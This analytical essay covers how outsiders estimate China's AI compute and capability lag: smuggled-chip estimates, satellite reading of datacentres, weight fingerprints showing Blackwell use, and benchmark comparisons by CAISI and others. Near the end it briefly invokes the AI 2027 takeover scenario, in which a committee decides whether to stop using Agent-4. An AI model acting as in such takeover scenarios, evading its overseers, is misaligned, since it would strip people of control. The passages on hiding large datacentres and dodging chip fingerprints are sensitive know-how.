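The export side gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese side 700,000. Blending the two produces the published figure of 660,000, which would be about a third of all China's compute. Epoch AI compares it with two other estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that released its paper as CNAS (2025), and one from ChinaTalk:

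| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for the Chinese side and some of its numbers from CNAS. If reporters misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

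Trade statistics offer a partly separate check, though some of the same hardware may appear in the Megaspeed case. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap isn't proof, because countries often record the same trade differently, but it suggests that the smuggling is large enough to show up in official trade data.

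The US government should be able to narrow these ranges by subpoenaing American sellers, asking Nvidia for serial numbers and recruiting brokers as informants. It is not publicly known how much of this it has done.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. American rules generally allow a Chinese customer to rent computing power in a datacentre outside China, subject to screening and limits on how it is used. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude this rented computing power.

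*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents through American cloud companies. The cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and the estimate subtracts what American AI laboratories rent. The lower figure would add about a third to the compute that China owns, including smuggled chips. The higher figure would multiply it almost sixfold, but it is the most that could be available and is almost certainly far above actual use.

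Cloud providers may not know the answer themselves, and if they do, they don't publish it. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute without a rule requiring providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Much of the information would be in American companies' billing records, which the government could get through regulation, without spying.

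### From a photograph to a training run

National totals do not show whether any one company has enough chips in one place to train a large model, so analysts also look at individual datacentres. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the private intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, draws on Strider's count of 207 AI datacentres owned by Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating. The count gives analysts some idea of where to point a satellite, but a site might hold a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand.

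Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the number of chips, building by building, at one campus in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts used seven high-resolution satellite images to date the start of land clearing to October 2023 and follow each building from shell to roof to cooling towers. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much power a building can take. The analysts left out the buildings on one side of the campus because the cooling there was too weak for AI work.

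They also had to estimate when each building began operating, so they looked in satellite images for water vapour, cars parked out front and coloured smears over the cooling towers. A spinning fan leaves a smear because the camera records different colours a moment apart. On this evidence, one building was running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by that August. The third raised the site's estimated capacity from 41,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000 within about three months. The site now has around 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacentre in the world.

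Epoch AI relied on company disclosures and on which chips Huawei had available to identify the type of chip, because the photographs did not show it. It took the share of racks in use, about 76%, from a published figure for the area, and dated the next building partly from a local government notice. China held an official ceremony when work on the site began. The estimate is therefore a good guide to what outsiders can learn about a site whose owners are fairly open, but they would learn much less about a secret site.

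Once an analyst has a power figure, the rest is arithmetic. Take a site with 100 megawatts, and assume that each H100-class chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, network and cooling. The site then holds about 70,000 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips average 40% of their peak, they produce

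70,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 65 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the main training run of Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could complete about nine runs of that size in the three months. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, so the estimate uses the amount for another Chinese model.

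The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Chinese developers may get as little as 15% of peak speed. Blackwell chips do more work per unit of power, and the table assumes 2 kilowatts apiece. Huawei's chips do less, since Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. Cunningham uses 30% of peak for large Huawei systems, based on Huawei's report of a training run. Failures and restarts can also waste much of a cluster's time, and the model includes the possibility that a cluster makes progress on only 40% of the days it runs.

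| What the 100-megawatt site holds and does | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips at 40% of peak | 4 × 10^26 |
| H100s at 40% of peak | 2 × 10^26 |
| Huawei chips at 30% of peak | 1 × 10^26 |
| H100s at 15% of peak | 8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei chips at 30%, progressing 40% of the time | 4 × 10^25 |
| The same, with a fifth of the work going to the final run | 9 × 10^24 |

The last row allows for experiments before a full run. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's total computing. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 40, but the building would look much the same from above in either case. Its cooling fans would also run if the site only answered users' questions and did no training.

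An analyst who knew the chip type could remove a good part of this uncertainty, and knowing what the chips were doing would remove most of the rest. Even with an exact figure for training compute, the analyst could not determine the model's abilities, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

### How large a site could stay hidden

There seems to be no published test of how large a datacentre could grow before a foreign agency noticed it, but the size of real training runs gives a rough idea. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a technical analysis from November 2026, estimates that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months to train K3, within a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's V3,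 and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048, so the method is probably not far off.

At 2 kilowatts each, 3,000 Blackwell chips draw 6 megawatts, and even 8,000 would need only 16. The first building at Horinger takes 42 megawatts. A model that persuaded some Americans that China had caught up could therefore have been trained in part of one ordinary datacentre, with no new construction for a satellite to see.

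A site that matched the largest American ones would be harder to hide. Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents and would need roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A project of that size needs transmission lines, substations, rows of generators and a great deal of cooling. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation, so a foreign agency would have many months to find one. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes it steadily harder for a country to keep pace in secret.

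Whether a site between those sizes can be detected depends largely on how hard its owner tries to hide it. A state could put tens of megawatts of chips into an old factory that already had a strong power connection, or among ordinary datacentres, where they would attract little attention. It could also pipe the heat into a river or the sea, avoiding most of the fans that would reveal the site. The guarded zone in *AI 2027* is beside a coastal nuclear plant, so it would have both power and cooling water nearby. The Americans in the scenario know where the zone is, which is plausible for a site of that size, but it would be harder for them to know how many chips are inside.

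Spreading the work over many small sites would hide more of it but slow the main training run. During that run, the chips constantly exchange results, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Splitting the run between distant buildings would make these delays worse. But much of the later work consists of running copies of a trained model side by side to generate and score answers, and the copies hardly need to communicate. Cunningham notes that China could use its assorted lesser chips for experiments and later training and keep its large uniform clusters for the main run. A satellite count of only the big clusters would then miss a good share of the programme.

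When a company rents chips abroad, photographs of the datacentre don't show who is using them. An analyst may be able to see the building in Malaysia or Thailand, and may even know who owns it and what chips it holds, without knowing who the tenant is. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs, about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysian datacentres for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to use. That is more than ten times as many as Moonshot probably needed for K3.

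### The claim about DeepSeek

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from shipping to China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's datacentre in Inner Mongolia, and that the government expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American hardware. The official also said that the model had probably learned from the outputs of American models. Reuters reported that the model could be released as soon as the following week, but did not make clear whether the official had given that date.

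The official would not say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not reply. The Chinese embassy objected to American export controls in general but did not deny the claim. The Information, an American technology publication, had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling in chips to train its next model.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, about seven weeks later than the report had suggested. The official may still have had good information. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays Chinese reporting that the company had lost time moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025. A source inside the company could have passed on a planned release date in good faith before it was delayed.

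DeepSeek did little to clarify whether it trained its model on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Its technical report described testing one of its methods on both, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

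Outsiders guessed at which chips had trained V4. Huawei announced that its newest systems would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, described a separate team that trained V4 further on 1,000 Huawei chips after its release. ChinaTalk concluded in April that DeepSeek had probably trained V4 on Nvidia hardware, but thought the company was limited to old Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. If the official was right, an experienced group of China-watchers was wrong about the chip generation two months after the government had told the press.

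In July somebody leaked a transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions for about four hours. Liang reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these would draw about 23 megawatts and could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its later training. Nothing in the transcript shows that DeepSeek used them for V4's main training run.

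Better evidence came in November, from V4's weights. Before training begins, a program fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers, all generated from a single starting number called the seed. The program divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on a chip with a different number of cores. Training adjusts the numbers but leaves some trace of their starting values.

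Unemployment Labs recovered those traces from published weights and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced them. In a search that large, the strongest match due to luck should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation. The best matches for the Chinese models with Blackwell fingerprints ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

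DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. The smaller one matches Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and the larger one matches the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips. The researchers confirmed the smaller model's match on a physical Blackwell chip. They ruled out the only alternative they could think of, specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a licence for export to China.

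The official's central claim therefore looks right. The fingerprint identifies only the chip on which DeepSeek created the model's starting values, and a company could create those on one machine and train on another. But it would have little reason to do that when both steps use the same software and the chips are already available. The finding is also consistent with the reports about Huawei, whose chips could have run later stages of the training.

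Inner Mongolia remains unconfirmed as the training site, since model weights don't show where they were trained. Satellite images wouldn't help much, because the region already has large datacentres full of Huawei chips and, by Unemployment Labs' estimates, the two V4 models needed at most a few thousand Blackwells each. DeepSeek was supposed to remove the technical signs, but it left at least one of them in files that anyone could download.

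This is the best public case of American officials correctly describing a Chinese model's hardware before its release. It also shows how little national chip totals reveal about individual models. Unemployment Labs estimated chip numbers for five Chinese models, which together would have needed fewer than 10,000 Blackwells, less than 4% of Epoch AI's median figure for smuggled compute. An agency could halve its error on the national total and still not know whether DeepSeek had the chips. The official's information probably came from the supply chain or from inside the company.

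### The claim about Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers containing the GB300, one of the banned Blackwell chips, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also accused the company of copying from an American model, but presented no evidence for that claim, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

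He published no technical evidence about the chips either. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to questions. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently.

If Moonshot only rented time on somebody else's chips in Thailand, it may not have broken any export rule, depending on who owned the machines and what the provider knew. Acquiring the servers would be more serious. Kratsios alleged both, though he qualified the part about training with the word "likely".

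K3's weights support his claim about the type of chip but provide no evidence about Thailand. Unemployment Labs matched the weights to a GB200 or GB300 and confirmed the result on a physical Blackwell chip. The two have the same number of cores, so the test cannot show which one Moonshot used. The company's models up to January 2026 match the older Hopper generation, so the change came in the first half of that year.

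More evidence appeared in November and points to a different country, China. Bloomberg obtained documents showing a deal by Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover 256 chips, far fewer than K3 needed. The B300 also has 148 cores, which doesn't match K3's fingerprint from a chip with 152.

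So even if the documents are genuine, they do not confirm what Kratsios said about K3, but they would suggest that Moonshot had more than one source of Blackwells. The weights of a coding model that the company posted six weeks before K3 offer a hint of the same thing, because a small part of them matches the B200 or B300.

Kratsios's claim is weaker evidence of what agencies know in advance than the claim about DeepSeek. He made it after K3 was already out and causing alarm, and the government had a political reason to attribute the model's success to rule-breaking. But he named a specific family of chips nearly four months before anyone published evidence for it, and that evidence matched his claim.

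The next test may be DeepSeek's V5 model, which the company plans to train on Huawei chips, according to a Chinese press report relayed by TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A similar claim has been checked before. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an Nvidia H800. Cunningham inferred from the memory figure that the chips were probably an older Huawei type or something similar, and estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days. Unemployment Labs then found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights, which is consistent with Meituan's claim.

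A clean result for V5 would prove less because Chinese developers now know about the fingerprint. They can avoid leaving one by generating a model's starting values on an ordinary processor, then training it on whatever chips they have.

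## Measuring how far behind a released model is

Someone has to test a model to find out how good it is, even if they know which chips trained it. Chinese developers have made testing easy by publishing the weights of most of their best models. In 2026 the American and British governments, several research groups and many commentators used test results to estimate how far behind China was. Their estimates range from a few weeks to a year, and some differ even for the same model.

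### Months, points and percentages

The commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of capability lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best one today. The forward-looking lag is how long the rival will need to match the leader's best model today. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking lag, because anyone can calculate it from scores and release dates, whereas the forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

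News reports often give a difference in score instead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and the percentage depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's V4 scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a set of hacking challenges V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Once the best models can answer nearly every question in a test, their scores will be close even if the models differ greatly in other ways.

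The percentage gap between two models also depends on where the scale sets zero. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, where zero is arbitrary, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores about 155.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 160, so K3 is about 3% worse. Subtracting 100 from every score would make K3 more than 7% worse without changing anything about the models.

A lag in months is hard to measure because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have the same score. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored between Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, which puts its lag at about six weeks. Using the same index, scaling01 drew a smooth trend line through each country's best models and found a lag of almost three months between the lines.

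### How the US government does it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so schools can compare students who sat easier or harder exams. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

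Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in ability multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI runs the models on the tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

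To evaluate V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, CAISI (2026) estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted these five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a task, and plotted them against the models' release dates.

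V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. V4 was therefore 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which makes the ratio of their odds

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

In July CAISI described the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. Taking the lower figure, the model implies these success rates:

| Task difficulty | V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
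|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for V4 | 10% | 25% | 58% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The three models get almost the same scores on easy tasks, although their abilities haven't changed. Averaging scores across easy and hard tasks also understates the difference. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like those in the top row and half like those in the bottom row, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 79%. Those averages imply that GPT-5.5 has less than four times V4's odds of success, even though it has 12.5 times V4's odds on each task.

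To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model with about the same ability as V4 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI gives V4's score a statistical margin of error of 28 points either way. The best American scores rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so that margin changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks either way.

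### Two months, or eight

DeepSeek's own results make V4 look much stronger. On the benchmarks the company chose to publish, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so that admission is probably better evidence than the benchmarks it selected.

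CAISI published V4's scores on nine benchmarks, which make it possible to see where the eight months come from:

| Benchmark | V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
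| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and nearly matched it on a fifth. A tester who left out the top three rows would have put V4 close to Opus 4.6, with a lag of two to three months. Those three tests therefore account for most of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI.

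Outsiders cannot rerun two of these tests. CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and keeps the tasks secret. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI used a version that only a few third parties may have seen. The hacking benchmark is public, but V4's score on it is estimated from only some of the tasks.

One reasonable argument against relying on such tests is that nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench contains errors or happens to suit American models. Another is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips, and a large American lead makes those controls look effective. Chris McGuire, one of the CFR fellows, concluded from V4 that the controls were effective.

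The secrecy of the questions is also uneven. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so DeepSeek had no chance to train on the questions. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet and had to send the questions to those companies' systems, though there is no sign that either company trained on them.

CAISI answers that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them for their results. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had installed the model correctly. Secret questions also have an advantage, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen.

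The GPQA check is only partly reassuring because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, whereas PortBench and the hacking challenges require the model to work through a long task using tools. CAISI ran those tasks with standard agent software, which could suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets.

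Still, V4's weakness on ARC-AGI-2, a test CAISI did not write, suggests that its PortBench result was not a fluke. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 performed like Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tasks. So V4 was probably further behind than DeepSeek's benchmarks implied, as the private tests indicated, though the eight-month figure is less certain. DeepSeek and both governments agree that V4 was worse than the best American models, but not on how many months behind it was.

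### Newer results

CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models other than V4. In November 2025 it found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, also with open weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, far below even Opus 4.6.

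China's lag thus appeared to fall from eight months to six in under two months. But CAISI had changed its tests in the meantime. The 15 benchmarks behind the July figures include no tests of abstract reasoning, and they leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst benchmarks. CAISI reports scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of them and seven points higher on the eighth, the hacking challenges, where V4's score is an estimate. Some of the apparent progress therefore probably comes from the change of tests.

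Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. A week later the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of its hacking skills, and updated it in August. The evaluation appears to be CAISI's most recent result for a Chinese model. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for milestones on the way to full control.

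K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a newspaper report. The official account, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), rounds K3's score to 32% and reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

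The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

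The evaluation does not give a lag in months. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire interprets it as showing that K3 is about six months behind on hacking. This estimate is uncertain because the institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and even that test is hard to compare over time. In CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, the best American score was 57%, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The rise to 76% presumably comes mostly from newer models, but differences in how the testers ran the benchmark may have contributed, since GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21% to 24%.

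### The other estimates

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its index also uses item response theory, but adds an estimate of how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. A separate analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), covers only the period since January 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. People easily confuse its four-month gap with the seven-month one because most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, such as some of Alibaba's.

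A Mozilla report likewise put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Center for a New American Security's report "Red Lines", translated in the Chinese site Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), puts the lag at 3 to 12 months. In the same report, models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored five to ten percentage points below American ones on a software benchmark. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that the lag was "several months or more".

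Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek emerged the gap had been two or three years, and that it was now two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The nine months is a possible future gap, unlike the eight months that CAISI measured.

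| Source | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four domains | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
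| scaling01, July 2026 | K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| CNAS, reported by Huxiu | Chinese models generally | 3 to 12 |
| Zhang, in China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese models generally | 2 to 3 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Where China may end up | Up to 9 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from which skills people test. K3's results vary more than most models' do. It beat every American model, including Fable 5, on a ranking of how well models build attractive web pages. It was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

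Averaging over many benchmarks helps only if the mix is sensible. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and scaling01 found none that tested hacking, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics. Artificial Analysis gives agent work and short coding problems 58% of the weight in its index, so scaling01 considers the index a fair guide to everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

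Training on the test questions can also make a lag look shorter. Public benchmark questions are all over the internet and may end up in a model's training data by accident or on purpose. A developer can also train honestly on the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks reward, which raises the scores more than the underlying ability. Either would explain why V4 did worse on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, and outsiders usually can't tell which happened. American companies have the same temptation, so public benchmarks understate the lag only if Chinese companies do this more. Some of the rise in Chinese scores may also come from distillation.

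Testers must also decide how long to let a model work. For the long tasks, CAISI set limits of 500,000 or a million tokens, giving input tokens less weight. In its main set of hacking tasks, UK AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. It found that raising the limit to 50 million did not change which American models the Chinese ones matched. The set-up affects scores even on short questions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

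Two models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4, so somebody with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4. The extra attempts would help only if V4 sometimes succeeded, which is far from certain. But K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which suggests that repeated attempts could help a model somewhat better than V4 at a similar price.

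The two institutes also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so someone comparing what is available to the public would find a smaller lag in hacking.

Finally, people count from different dates. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the lag at under two months by comparing the release dates of Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6, though they came out nearly two and a half months apart. A reply argues for about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview internally in February. Employees had access from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. As in the comparison of R1 with o1, counting from an internal date for only one of the models makes the lag look too long.

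### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing fast when measured by percentage scores. Bloomberg Intelligence reported an average gap of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, with 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. These figures are hard to compare with other estimates, because Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was much higher.

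Backward-looking estimates of the lag, in months, show no clear trend. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published in May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated a lag of three to six months, and most estimates from 2026 fall in that range or slightly above it. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But Edwards and Emberson found that the average lag of open-weight models had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four.

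Others think China is falling further behind. The trend lines in CAISI's May chart were moving apart, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took this as a widening gap. Z.ai founder Tang Jie has warned that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. McGuire thought the same in April, because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. But by the end of July he had concluded that China was staying six to eight months behind.

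These views conflict partly because a backward-looking lag doesn't change when the best model suddenly improves. V4 matched GPT-5, so its lag was eight months whether GPT-5.5 scored 1260 or 1100, but GPT-5.5's score makes a large difference to how far China still has to go. If GPT-5 was about as capable as V4, the best American scores rose by roughly 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or 33 a month. They then rose another 261 in two and a half months, or about 100 a month. Chinese models would need about 14 months to gain the 460 points separating V4 from GPT-5.5 at the slower pace, and under five at the faster one.

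The gap in ability almost certainly widened in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, even though the lag in months stayed about the same. K3 then narrowed the gap somewhat, but only briefly on Artificial Analysis's index. It ranked third there in July and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

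scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by extending the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index to the estimated score of Mythos Preview. The trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched the model, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it somewhat earlier, around the end of 2026. American scores were rising fast enough that the two countries' trend lines never crossed.

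## Estimating models a rival has not released

Every estimate of China's lag in months is based on a model that somebody could test. In the takeover scenarios, the models that decide the outcome stay inside the companies that built them. When the committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether to stop using Agent-4, it relies on a belief about DeepCent's best internal model, which DeepCent has good reason to keep from American testers. An agency assessing such a model has no test scores or release date. Most of what it can observe is the project around the model, such as its chips, staff and money, which tells it little about what the model can do.

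### What each kind of evidence can show

A rival's compute sets only a high upper limit on the training it could have done. A 100-megawatt site could perform between 9 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 90 days, depending on its chips and how well the developer runs them. Kimi K3's main run probably took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who found such a site could therefore say only that the rival might have trained a model with sixteen times K3's compute, or might not have finished a run as large as K3's. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model, as the comparison of Llama 3 with DeepSeek's V3 showed.

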